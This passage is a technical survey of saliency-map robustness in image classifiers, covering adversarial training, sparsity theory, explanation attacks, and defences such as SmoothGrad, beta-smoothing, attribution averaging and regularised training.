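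A map that marks the object may still be unfaithful, because the network may rely on the background. Two other tests in the same study measure the network's output, and their results conflict. Maps of adversarially trained networks scored better when the highest-scoring pixels were deleted, while maps of ordinary networks scored better when those pixels were inserted into a blank image. Nourelahi and colleagues found that both results depend largely on the network's confidence, which was about 1.8 times lower after adversarial training. A less confident network starts from a lower probability, so it scores better on deletion and worse on insertion regardless of the map.

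Theorists have explained the cleaner maps in two ways. The older explanation is about alignment, meaning how closely the gradient resembles the image. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, credit Etmann and colleagues (2019), among others, with a theoretical justification for linear classifiers. The geometry is simple when the classifier has no constant term. The distance from an image $x$ to the boundary $w^\top x = 0$ is

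$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos(x,w)|.$$

For an image of a given length, the distance an attacker must move it is proportional to the cosine between the image and its gradient map. Training that increases this distance therefore has to make the map look more like the image.

This exact relationship no longer holds once the model has a constant term, because a large constant can move the boundary away without changing $w$. In a deep network, the boundary is also curved, so the gradient at the image may not point towards the nearest part of the boundary. A saliency map can also resemble the image without being faithful to the model, since a copy of the photograph would score perfectly on resemblance.

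When the attacker's budget is in the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest change per pixel that reaches the boundary is $|w^\top x|/\|w\|_1$. For a single image, this distance is largest when $w$ puts all its weight on the pixel with the largest absolute value. An ℓ∞ budget therefore favors a sparse map, with few large entries, rather than the map resembling the image that an ℓ2 budget favors.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the gradient

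Lunk and colleagues extend the argument about sparsity to a class of nonlinear networks. In a two-class problem with labels 0 and 1, a network output $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the loss $|f(x)-y|$, an image with label 0 has loss $f(x)$. Its worst loss within the budget is the highest value that $f$ reaches there, which equals the ordinary loss plus the rise in $f$. For a small ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon$, that rise is about $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$. For label 1, the worst loss is higher than the ordinary loss by about the same amount, because $f$ can fall that far. Adversarial training then amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient.

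An ℓ1 penalty favours sparse gradients. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have an ℓ2 norm of about 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and about 1.4, so the ℓ1 penalty is smaller for the vector that uses a single feature. If the attacker's budget is in the ℓ2 norm, the penalty is on the gradient's ℓ2 norm, which is about the same for both vectors.

The theorem concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their training objective adds two terms to the average loss: the adversarial penalty with budget ε, and weight decay, a penalty λ on the squared weights. Lunk and colleagues let the number of training examples $n$ and the number of hidden units $m$ grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero in proportion. With probability one, some subsequence of the best networks then converges to a classifier that has the lowest achievable expected loss and, among all classifiers with that loss, minimises

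$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

Here μ is the density of the data and α is the limit of λ/ε. The Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures the complexity of $f$ as the smallest weight penalty with which a network of unlimited width can represent it. In this limit, adversarial training selects, from equally good classifiers, the one that best balances small ℓ1 gradients and low complexity.

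Several conditions restrict what this means for real networks:

- **The budget.** It has to vanish, but not too fast. For example, $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ with $m = n$ is slow enough. The theorem does not say how close a network with a fixed budget such as 8/255 comes to the limit.
- **The data.** Their density must be continuous for each class and positive throughout the input region. Photographs probably violate this, because most arrangements of pixel values never occur in them.
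- **The optimisation.** The theorem describes networks that minimise the objective, or come very close. It does not show that training finds them.
- **The loss.** The objective matches standard adversarial training exactly only for certain losses, which do not include the usual cross-entropy.

Some experiments go well beyond these conditions. Lunk and colleagues first built a two-dimensional problem with a central square where both labels were equally likely, so the data did not determine the boundary there. Ordinary training produced a boundary that wound back and forth through the square. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced one with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on a single feature. Training against ℓ2 attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary.

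They then measured sparsity on images with the Hoyer index,

$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d-1},$$

which is 1 if only one entry of the map $v$ differs from zero and 0 if all entries have the same size. For networks with one hidden layer that distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the index was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem.

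The index also rose with the ℓ∞ training budget in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, two deep networks that the theorem does not cover. In a ResNet-18 with ℓ2 training, the index fell slightly as the budget grew. This comparison is the best evidence for the theory, because both kinds of adversarial training made the network more robust but only ℓ∞ training made its gradients sparser.

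The effect is modest, however. If the index covers all 3,072 input numbers, independent Gaussian noise has a value of about 0.21, so the adversarially trained frog-and-ship networks had maps about as sparse as noise. Lunk and colleagues note that very few gradient entries in the ImageNet network were exactly zero, although most were extremely small. They also report the share of entries below fixed thresholds, but that share rises whenever the whole gradient shrinks, so only a measure that ignores scale, such as the Hoyer index, can show that the normalised map has changed.

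### Why a small or sparse gradient can still be unstable

A small or sparse gradient can still be unstable. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has the sparsest gradient possible, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a change of 0.01 in each input can switch one for the other. The average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ has the gradient (½, ½) everywhere, which is stable but not sparse. Both gradients have an ℓ1 norm of 1 wherever they exist, so the ℓ1 penalty is the same for both functions. The complexity term is the only one of the theorem's two terms that favours the average.

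Multiplying the maximum by 0.01 makes its gradient a hundred times smaller and the prediction harder to change, but the normalised map still jumps by 90 degrees at the same place. In a smooth network, shrinking the gradient can even make the map less stable. If training halves the gradient's length but leaves the Hessian unchanged, the map's direction can change twice as fast.

Rank correlation is also less informative for sparse maps, because tiny changes can reorder their many near-zero entries. A developer who wants stable maps therefore has to control how the gradient changes and measure the result, instead of relying on how clean the maps look.

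### Whether a map reveals an attack on the prediction

Saliency maps could serve as a warning of prediction attacks if the attacks left visible traces in them. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, looked for such traces in VGG16. They changed the predicted class of ImageNet photographs with FGSM, iterative FGSM, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that alters the label. They compared the map for the class predicted on the clean image with the map for the class predicted on the altered one. The two maps looked the same for every existing method they tried.

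This result is compatible with the evidence that maps are fragile. A prediction attack moves the image in a direction that changes the scores. The angles measured by Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that this direction is unrelated to the one in which the map is most fragile. If so, the attack need not disturb the map much more than random noise does, and noise leaves the map's overall shape intact. Gu and Tresp also judged the maps by eye, so a statistical test might find differences that a viewer would miss.

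Gu and Tresp argue that a saliency map should change when the classifier's decision changes. The usual methods explain the score of one class, but the same pixels can support several classes. Gu and Tresp therefore normalise the guided backpropagation maps of two classes separately in each colour channel, subtract one from the other and keep the positive part. In one of their examples, VGG16 classified a vulture as a kite after the attack, and the highlighted area in the new map moved from the bird's head to its wings. But they assume that the attacker does not know about their method.

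*Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) starts from the opposite premise, that the activated region of an adversarial example can lie away from the main object. The detector computes a Grad-CAM map, uses it to make a modified image that contains the activated features, and adds noise to break up any adversarial pattern. It then compares the network's predictions for the original and modified images, and rejects the input if the predictions differ too much. Ye and colleagues claim a detection rate of generally over 80% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

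Such a rate would not refute the negative result, because the detector also crops the image and adds noise. Adversarial patterns often depend on precise pixel values, so these changes might undo the attack even if the map marked the same region as before. Replacing the Grad-CAM region with a random region of the same size would show how much the map contributes.

The detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate. For example, if one image in 1,000 were adversarial, and the detector caught 80% of those but also rejected 5% of ordinary images, fewer than 2% of the rejected images would be adversarial.

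Ye and colleagues consider it sufficient to test a detector on FGSM and Carlini–Wagner attacks. But neither attack takes the detector into account, and an attacker who knows about it can. To change the output to $g_{\text{target}}$ while keeping the original map $h(x)$, the attacker can reverse the roles of the two terms in the loss of Dombrowski and colleagues:

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}})-h(x)\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-g_{\text{target}}\|^2.$$

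An attacker targeting the detector of Ye and colleagues would also add a term that makes the modified image receive the same wrong label. A detector that depends on the map has to withstand this kind of attack before its detection rate is meaningful evidence of security.

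## Smoothing the map after training

A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and explanation attacks exploit those jumps. Many people who need a stable map cannot retrain the network, but they can change how they compute the map. They can average it over noisy copies of the input, compute it from a copy of the network with smoother activation functions, or combine maps from several attribution methods.

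### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging over noisy inputs. One adds Gaussian noise to the image, computes the map, repeats this $n$ times with fresh noise and takes the mean:

$$\hat\Phi(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi(x+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Any attribution method can supply the map $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ is the plain gradient, its average over the noisy copies of $x$ approaches the gradient of a blurred score as the number of samples grows. The blurred score at $x$ is the mean of the network's score over all the noisy copies. Blurring rounds off the kinks in the score, so the gradient changes direction more slowly as $x$ changes.

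The user has to choose $n$ and σ. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples, and Dombrowski and colleagues give 10 to 50 as typical. A small $n$ can make the map unreliable. For example, for the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at the input (1.00, 0.99), each noisy copy has the gradient (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which number is larger after the noise is added. With σ = 0.12, the average over many copies is about (0.52, 0.48). At (0.99, 1.00) it is about (0.48, 0.52), so smoothing reduces the angle between the two maps from 90 degrees to about 5. But an average over only 10 copies is typically 18 degrees away from its long-run value, and an average over 50 copies is typically 8 degrees away. Two runs on the same input can therefore differ by more than the 5 degrees that separate the two inputs' long-run averages. Using the same noise for both inputs largely removes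 this problem, because only about one copy in 20 then has a different gradient at the two inputs.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10% to 20% of the input range, or about 26 to 51 on a scale from 0 to 255. They judged the maps by eye and found that the best σ depends on the image. A map that looks clean may still describe the network poorly, so their range is only a starting point.

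Noise of this size also pushes many pixels outside the valid range. A black pixel falls outside it in half of the copies, and a mid-grey pixel in fewer than one in a thousand at σ = 15%. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these samples and puts the share of this "inherent noise" at up to 12.62%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps every copy within the range. Clipping does this, but the noise then no longer averages to zero. Black pixels can only get brighter, by 6% of the range on average when σ is 15%.

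The network may also stop recognising the noisy copies. Uniform noise made the model of Kiourti and colleagues misclassify half the copies of one image. If that model took pixel values from 0 to 1, SmoothGrad's usual noise has a standard deviation 3.5 to 7 times that of the uniform noise. A SmoothGrad map for "dog" may then consist mostly of gradients at images the network does not classify as dogs. Anyone choosing σ should record both how stable the map is and how many copies keep the original label.

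### β-smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network's activation functions instead of adding noise to its input. Their method, β-smoothing, replaces every ReLU with softplus when computing the map, but the original ReLU network still makes the prediction. The idea follows from their curvature theorem, which sets a limit, proportional to β, on how far a gradient map can turn. They found that a β of around 1 works well.

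In the example, the network computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. With β = 10, the maps at the two inputs are (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525), about 6 degrees apart.

A β-smoothed gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as the plain gradient. SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input. For integrated gradients with 30 steps, SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies would take 1,500 gradient calculations, while β-smoothing would take 30. β-smoothing also gives the same map every time because it uses no random draws.

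### Why the two methods agree for one layer

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that β-smoothing is a form of SmoothGrad for a network with a single unit, $g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$. The proof starts with a single number $z$ and looks for a noise distribution $p$ that turns a ReLU into softplus on average:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\int p(\epsilon)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\epsilon)\,d\epsilon.$$

Differentiating once turns the ReLU into a step from 0 to 1, so the right-hand side becomes the probability that the noise is below $z$. The left-hand side becomes the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$. Differentiating again gives the density of the noise:

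$$p_\beta(\epsilon)=\frac{\beta}{\big(e^{\beta\epsilon/2}+e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\big)^2}.$$

This is the logistic distribution, a bell curve close to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.74/β.

For an image, only the part of the noise that points along $w$ affects $w^\top x$, and the unit multiplies that part by the length of $w$. Averaging the gradient over noise with parameter β therefore gives the gradient of a softplus unit with parameter $\beta/\|w\|$:

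$$\mathbb E_{\epsilon\sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla g(x-\epsilon)\big]=\nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x).$$

The last step is not always exact, because Dombrowski and colleagues draw independent logistic noise for each input value, and a weighted sum of logistic variables is not generally logistic. The equality is exact if the noise along $w$ is logistic, for example when $w$ has only one nonzero weight. When $w$ covers many pixels, the sum is nearly Gaussian, so the averaged unit is close to softplus but not identical to it.

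The formula also converts between β and the standard deviation of the input noise. In the example, the unit that compares $x_1$ with $x_2$ has a weight vector of length $\sqrt2$, so a softplus with β = 10 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.12. This is why the two methods gave nearly the same maps.

Dombrowski and colleagues stress that the theorem does not cover deeper networks, where β-smoothing acts separately at every layer, while SmoothGrad adds noise once and the noise then spreads through the network. They still found that the two methods produce visually similar maps, both much less grainy than the plain gradient map.

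### The price of a smoother map

At (1.00, 0.99), a tiny change in $x_2$ has no effect on the maximum, yet both smoothed maps give $x_2$ almost half of the importance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes SmoothGrad's attributions as slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient's, but in this example the difference is large. Whether the difference is an error depends on the size of change the user has in mind. The last column of the table gives the average rate at which the maximum responds as each number moves up and down by 0.1.

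| Input | Gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.12, many samples | β-smoothing, β = 10 | Response to changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | (1, 0) | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | (0, 1) | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.475, 0.525) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| (1.00, 0.80) | (1, 0) | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.88, 0.12) | (1, 0) |

In the first two rows, the smoothed maps describe changes of 0.1 much better than the gradient does. In the third row, they give $x_2$ 12% of the importance even though $x_2$ would have to rise by more than 0.2 to have any effect. More smoothing makes the map more stable but spreads importance to features that would need larger changes to affect the output.

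A low β can also make the map depend on how the network computes its output. Replacing both ReLUs in the example with softplus at β = 1 gives a map of about (0.50, 0.23) at both inputs. The two maps are less than one degree apart, but they make $x_1$ look about twice as important as $x_2$. This imbalance comes from the way the network is wired, since the maximum is symmetric in the two numbers.

For the same reason, a β that works for one network may not suit another. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change a ReLU network's output. In the softplus copy, this rescaling has the same effect as raising that unit's β from 1 to 10. Two networks that give the same output for every input can therefore have different β-smoothed maps.

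### Attacks on smoothed maps

Dombrowski and colleagues first checked whether smoothing could undo a manipulation aimed at the ordinary map. They took images they had altered to produce a chosen target map and recomputed the maps with lower and lower values of β. The target faded and the original map reappeared for every attribution method they considered. Increasing σ in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

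This only shows that smoothing works against an attacker who doesn't expect it. They also attacked the smoothed maps directly, with 100 targeted attacks on the gradient and on layer-wise relevance propagation. Each attack had three versions, aimed at the ordinary map, the SmoothGrad map with 10 samples and the β-smoothed map with β = 0.8. The smoothed maps were mostly less similar to their targets than the ordinary maps were, as measured by mean squared error, structural similarity and Pearson correlation. The changes to the images were about as large as before, or larger. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing gave comparable protection, and β-smoothing also made all six attribution methods in the original study harder to manipulate.

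Softplus has a nonzero second derivative, so the attacker could optimise the defended map itself, without an approximation. This makes the β-smoothing result more credible, because the defence did not succeed merely by hiding the gradient that the attack needs.

But the attacks on smoothed maps may have been too short. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked most of the ordinary maps for 1,500 steps, but in five of six cases they attacked the β-smoothed map for 500 steps or fewer, mostly with lower learning rates. A smooth objective may need fewer steps, and longer attacks would show whether it did. The comparison also measures how closely a map approaches a chosen target. Smoothed maps contain less fine detail, so they may be harder to turn into a particular picture even if an attacker can still move the highlighted area.

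SmoothGrad has a further weakness in high dimensions. Its noise is large at each pixel but points in a random direction, so its standard deviation along any single direction is only σ. If an attacker changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8 out of 255, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is 81 times a σ of 15% of the pixel range. The noisy copies of the original and attacked images therefore barely overlap, even though each pixel has changed by much less than the noise. Averaging may still weaken an attack that depends on exactly which units switch, but noise larger than the per-pixel limit ε does not guarantee this. Proofs based on random smoothing therefore define the attacker's budget carefully.

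### Replacing the activations in the classifier itself

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested a version of the idea in which the softplus network also makes the predictions. They trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and then replaced its ReLUs with softplus at β = 1 without further training. They also replaced the ReLUs in a vision transformer with GELU, another smooth activation function.

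Their sensitivity measure scales each gradient map to length 1 and searches for the perturbation that moves the map furthest, with a small penalty for changing the network's output. A value of 0 means the map did not move, and 2 is roughly the maximum.

| Network | Activation | Accuracy | Sensitivity under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 77% | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | Softplus, after training | 10% | 0.00 |
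| Vision transformer | ReLU | 67% | 0.11 |
| Vision transformer | GELU, after training | 59% | 0.06 |

The ResNet's sensitivity fell to zero, but its accuracy of 10% on ten classes is no better than random guessing. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that a network's maps can become perfectly robust only once its accuracy has collapsed. A likely cause of the collapse is that softplus always outputs more than ReLU. At β = 1, a unit whose input is zero outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and over 50 layers the excess can push the activations far from the values the network was trained on. A ResNet-50 that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained with softplus from the start reached 75%, so softplus itself is not the problem.

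The sensitivity of 0.00 is also doubtful as a worst case, because the same softplus network had an average sensitivity of 0.13 under random perturbations. A worst case cannot be smaller than an average over perturbations of the same size, so either the random perturbations were larger or the attack missed stronger ones. The attack took 10 steps of 0.01 within a radius of 1, so it could cover only a tenth of the permitted distance if the step size and radius use the same norm. For gradient × input, the ReLU network also had a lower sensitivity under attack (0.12) than under random perturbations (0.25).

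Replacing the activations did not always help either. For a small vision transformer on STL10, a dataset with few labelled images, it raised the sensitivity of the gradient map from 0.69 to 0.77.

β-smoothing avoids the loss of accuracy because the ReLU network still makes the predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues can therefore say that they smooth only the explanation and leave the model unchanged. But for the same network, input, class score and β, the map is identical whether or not the softplus copy also makes the predictions. If β-smoothing were applied to the ResNet-50, users would see labels from a network with 77% accuracy beside maps from a copy that guesses.

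Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that using one architecture to classify and another to explain defeats the purpose of the explanation. The objection is weaker the more closely the two networks agree. It also applies in part to SmoothGrad, which explains a blurred version of the score. The collapse of one ResNet-50 doesn't show that the VGG-16 of Dombrowski and colleagues would fail in the same way, but this is easy to check before using β-smoothing, by running the softplus copy on a test set and counting how often it gives the same label as the original. If they often disagree, β is too low.

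### Averaging several attribution methods

Rieger and Hansen keep the original network and average the maps of different attribution methods. They scale each map to sum to one and take the mean, a procedure they call AGG-Mean. Their justification assumes that a true map $\hat E$ exists. If $E_1,\dots,E_J$ are the maps from $J$ methods and $\bar E$ is their mean, then

$$\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\hat E\|^2=\|\bar E-\hat E\|^2+\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\bar E\|^2.$$

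The left-hand side is the average error of the methods. The last term measures how much the methods disagree, and it cannot be negative, so the error of the mean map is never larger than the average error. The mean map can still have a larger error than the best single method, and averaging does not remove a mistake that all the methods share.

The equation concerns only accuracy. As for stability, a perturbation can never move the mean map further than it moves the individual methods' maps on average. An attacker who changes only one of three maps moves the mean only a third as far as that map. To move the mean further, the attacker needs a single perturbation that changes all three maps in the same way.

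Rieger and Hansen found signs that an attack on one explanation method transfers poorly to another. They altered 100 images to change the guided backpropagation maps of VGG16, then computed maps for the same images with layer-wise relevance propagation. For most images, these second maps moved much less towards the target. A defender could therefore gain protection by keeping the choice of method secret, but only until the attacker discovered the method or attacked every likely method together.

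They also tested an attacker who knows the network, the explanation methods and their proportions in the average, and who attacks the average directly. The average combined the gradient, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. They measured the rise in similarity to the target map, because some methods produce similar maps for any two images even without an attack. Pearson correlation with the target rose by 0.54 for the average and by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. The overlap of the top 10% of pixels rose by 0.24 for the average and by 0.40 to 0.49 for single methods. Averaging therefore made the attack less effective, but a rise of 0.54 in correlation is still large, since a perfect defence would allow no rise.

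Averaging may also make a map more faithful. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) tested this by removing image segments in order of importance and measuring how quickly the network's output fell. AGG-Mean scored higher than every single method on four of five ImageNet networks and tied with guided backpropagation on the fifth, ResNet-50. That average combined five methods, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, so the result does not show how faithful the three-method average from the attack test is.

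The 2019 paper also describes AGG-Var, which divides the mean at each pixel by the disagreement between the methods plus a constant, so pixels on which the methods disagree score lower. Rieger and Hansen did not test AGG-Var as a defence because the division makes the attack hard to optimise. This difficulty does not show that AGG-Var is robust, since a better optimiser might overcome it.

The effect of averaging several methods' maps depends on how much the methods differ. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline all give (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second, after scaling to sum to one. Their mean therefore jumps by 90 degrees between the two inputs, as each map does.

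Methods that differ a lot may be measuring different things. In the earlier example of the two investments, the gradient assigns 90% of the importance to the second investment, while gradient × input assigns 91% to the first. Averaging them gives each investment almost exactly half, which reflects neither the effect of the next unit of money nor where the total came from.

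## Training a network to have stable maps

Smoothing a saliency map after training can produce a stable explanation of a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction. Retraining avoids this mismatch by changing the network itself so that its unsmoothed gradient changes direction less between similar inputs. Retraining also changes the network's predictions, so its accuracy has to be tested again, and some retraining methods take several times as long as ordinary training.

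Most methods for training a network to have stable saliency maps add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty can apply to the attributions, to the gradient or the Hessian, or to the ranking of the features. Another approach adds no penalty and only raises the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

### Penalising the attributions of the loss

In 2019, Jiefeng Chen and colleagues proposed robust attribution regularisation. For each training example $x$ with label $y$, the method searches for a nearby input $x'$ and penalises the attributions of the change in loss between the two:

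$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[L(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}s\big(\mathrm{IG}^L(x,x')\big)\Big].$$

θ is the network's weights, and $\mathrm{IG}^L(x,x')$ is the integrated gradients map of the loss, which divides the change in loss from the baseline $x$ to the input $x'$ among the pixels. The function $s$ measures the size of that map, for example by its ℓ1 norm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

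Adversarial training is the special case in which λ is 1 and $s$ simply adds up the entries. Integrated gradients are complete, so the entries sum to $L(x',y)-L(x,y)$. The expression in brackets then becomes

$$L(x,y)+\max_{x'}\big[L(x',y)-L(x,y)\big]=\max_{x'}L(x',y),$$

which is the worst loss within the budget, the quantity that adversarial training minimises.

Positive and negative attributions can cancel in a plain sum. Suppose a perturbation changes two pixels, and one change raises the loss by 3 while the other lowers it by 3. The total loss stays the same, so adversarial training adds no penalty for the perturbation, but the ℓ1 norm of the attributions is 6. This difference could matter for explanation attacks, which search for perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged.

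With a small budget, however, the two penalties are almost the same. Over a short step $\delta$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is about $\delta_i\,\partial L/\partial x_i$, and both the sum and the ℓ1 norm can reach about $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|_1$. The penalties differ only where the gradient changes noticeably within the budget.

The penalty also doesn't measure how far a saliency map turns. For example, suppose the input moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), with a score in place of the loss. The attributions of the change are −0.005 for $x_1$ and +0.005 for $x_2$, whether the score is $\max(x_1,x_2)$ or the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$. They are the same for the maximum because each number determines it for half of the path. But the gradient map of the maximum turns by 90 degrees, while that of the average doesn't turn.

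The search makes the method require a lot of computation. With 10 search steps and 10 points on each path, the method takes 100 gradient calculations per training example, and the training code must differentiate through each of them. Adversarial training with 10 search steps takes 10 gradient calculations per example and needs no second derivatives.

### Penalising the gradient or the Hessian

A penalty on the gradient needs no search for a nearby input. Mehrpanah and colleagues test one that adds

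$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x\log p_y(x)\big\|_2^2$$

to the loss, where $p_y(x)$ is the network's probability for the correct class. They call this explicit curvature regularisation, but the formula contains the length of the gradient, not the Hessian. A short gradient can still change direction quickly, so any effect on the map's stability has to be indirect.

One such effect comes from the softmax. Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the class scores have constant gradients, and the Hessian of the log-probability is

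$$-J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J,$$

where each row of $J$ is the gradient of one class score and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. $J$ appears twice. If training halves all the score gradients and leaves the probabilities at $x$ unchanged, the Hessian falls to a quarter of its size and the gradient to half, so the map turns half as fast. This calculation leaves out the jumps at the edges between regions, which the penalty may or may not reduce.

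To update the weights, the training code has to differentiate the input gradient with respect to every weight. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that this made training about four times slower.

Penalising the Hessian targets the turning of the map more directly. The code never needs the whole matrix. If $v$ is a random vector whose entries are +1 or −1, the average of $\|Hv\|_2^2$ equals the sum of all the squared Hessian entries, and two gradients give an estimate of $Hv$:

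$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla S(x+hv)-\nabla S(x)}{h}.$$

In a ReLU network, the Hessian of the raw scores is zero at almost every input, so penalizing the exact Hessian has no effect. The developer can instead train with softplus, or estimate the Hessian by finite differences with a step $h$ large enough to cross some of the boundaries between linear regions.

### Keeping the most important features on top

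A small overall change in a saliency map can still replace the features that people look at. In *Robust Ranking Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) show two altered versions of one image. The first version's map was 0.10 from the original map in ℓ2 distance and kept 92% of the original map's top 50 pixels. The second version's map was closer, at 0.07, but kept only 36%.

Their method, R2ET, therefore protects the ranking. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, start from the gap between two features' scores, $h_{ij}(x)=\Phi_i(x)-\Phi_j(x)$, where feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$. They define the "thickness" of the pair as the average gap along straight lines from $x$ to nearby inputs. Estimating it directly takes many gradients. With 10 nearby inputs and 10 points on each line, every training example would need 200 backward passes.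 They replace the thickness with a lower bound,

$$h_{ij}(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\big\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\big\|_2,$$

which takes two backward passes. $H_i$ is the row of the Hessian that describes how the score of feature $i$ changes with the input. The bound rises when the gap widens or the Hessian shrinks, and the training objective rewards both:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[L(x,y)-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}h_{ij}(x)+\lambda_2\|H(x)\|_2\Big].$$

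With $\lambda_1=0$, only the Hessian penalty remains. Chen and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because two features with nearly equal scores can swap ranks even when the map changes slowly. They also prove that their objective is equivalent to a kind of adversarial training in which a separate perturbation attacks each pair of features. Running that version would multiply the computation by the number of attack steps.

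The lower bound uses the Hessian at $x$ alone, so it is reliable only if the Hessian stays roughly constant within the budget. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at (1.00, 0.99), the gap is 1 and the Hessian is zero, so the formula gives a thickness of at least 1. But along the path to (0.99, 1.00), the gap is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so the average is zero.

Adding up the gaps can also reward the wrong map. As an illustration, take four features and $k=2$:

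| Scores, highest first | Sum of the four gaps | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.19, 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The first map, in which a tiny change can swap the second and third features, scores better on the objective. A faster variant, R2ET-mm, compares only $k$ pairs of features, placed symmetrically above and below rank $k$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $k=100$, this reduces the number of pairs from 297,200 to 100. The variant also gives more weight to the features near the cut-off.

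Chen and colleagues tested R2ET on three tables of personal records, two image datasets and two sets of brain networks. They report that it preserved the top features better than Hessian penalties and adversarial training did, with similar accuracy. R2ET is best suited to tabular data, where people read individual features.

### Five training methods on the same images

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several methods on Imagenette, training each network from scratch and attacking the gradient maps of 500 images per network. Their sensitivity measure is about $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where α is the angle between the original and attacked maps, so one can convert the averages to angles. The figures below are for a ResNet-50, and the numbers after ± show the spread.

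| Training method | Accuracy | Sensitivity under attack | Equivalent angle | Sensitivity to random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 77% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 36° | 0.23 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 17° | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 12° | 0.19 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 6° | 0.15 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 6° | 0.15 |

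Sharpness-aware minimisation resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the input. Both need an extra backward pass for every update. The large learning rate was 0.5, a hundred times the 0.005 used for the other networks, and added almost nothing to the training time. On these figures, the large learning rate matches the gradient penalty in about a quarter of the time.

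The spreads are large, though. A sensitivity of 0.10 ± 0.24 would result if 85% of the maps stayed still and the other 15% turned by about 40 degrees, so it does not mean that every map turned by about 6 degrees. With 500 images, the difference between 0.61 and 0.10 is far too large to be due to the choice of images, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.10 could be.

For the gradient penalty and the large learning rate, random perturbations moved the maps more on average (0.15) than the attack did (0.11 and 0.10). As with the softplus ResNet-50, the attack may have missed the worst perturbations, unless the random ones were larger. The large learning rate reduced the movement from 0.23 to 0.15 under random perturbations, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 0.61 to 0.10 under the attack.

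The way they computed the maps could have weakened the attack. They used the gradient of the log-probability, which has nonzero second derivatives even in a ReLU network, so they did not replace the ReLUs during the attack. But inside a linear region, those derivatives come only from the softmax. The attack can use them to change the mixture of rival classes in the map, but not to find the nearest edge of the region. Repeating the attack with softplus in place of the ReLUs would show whether this matters.

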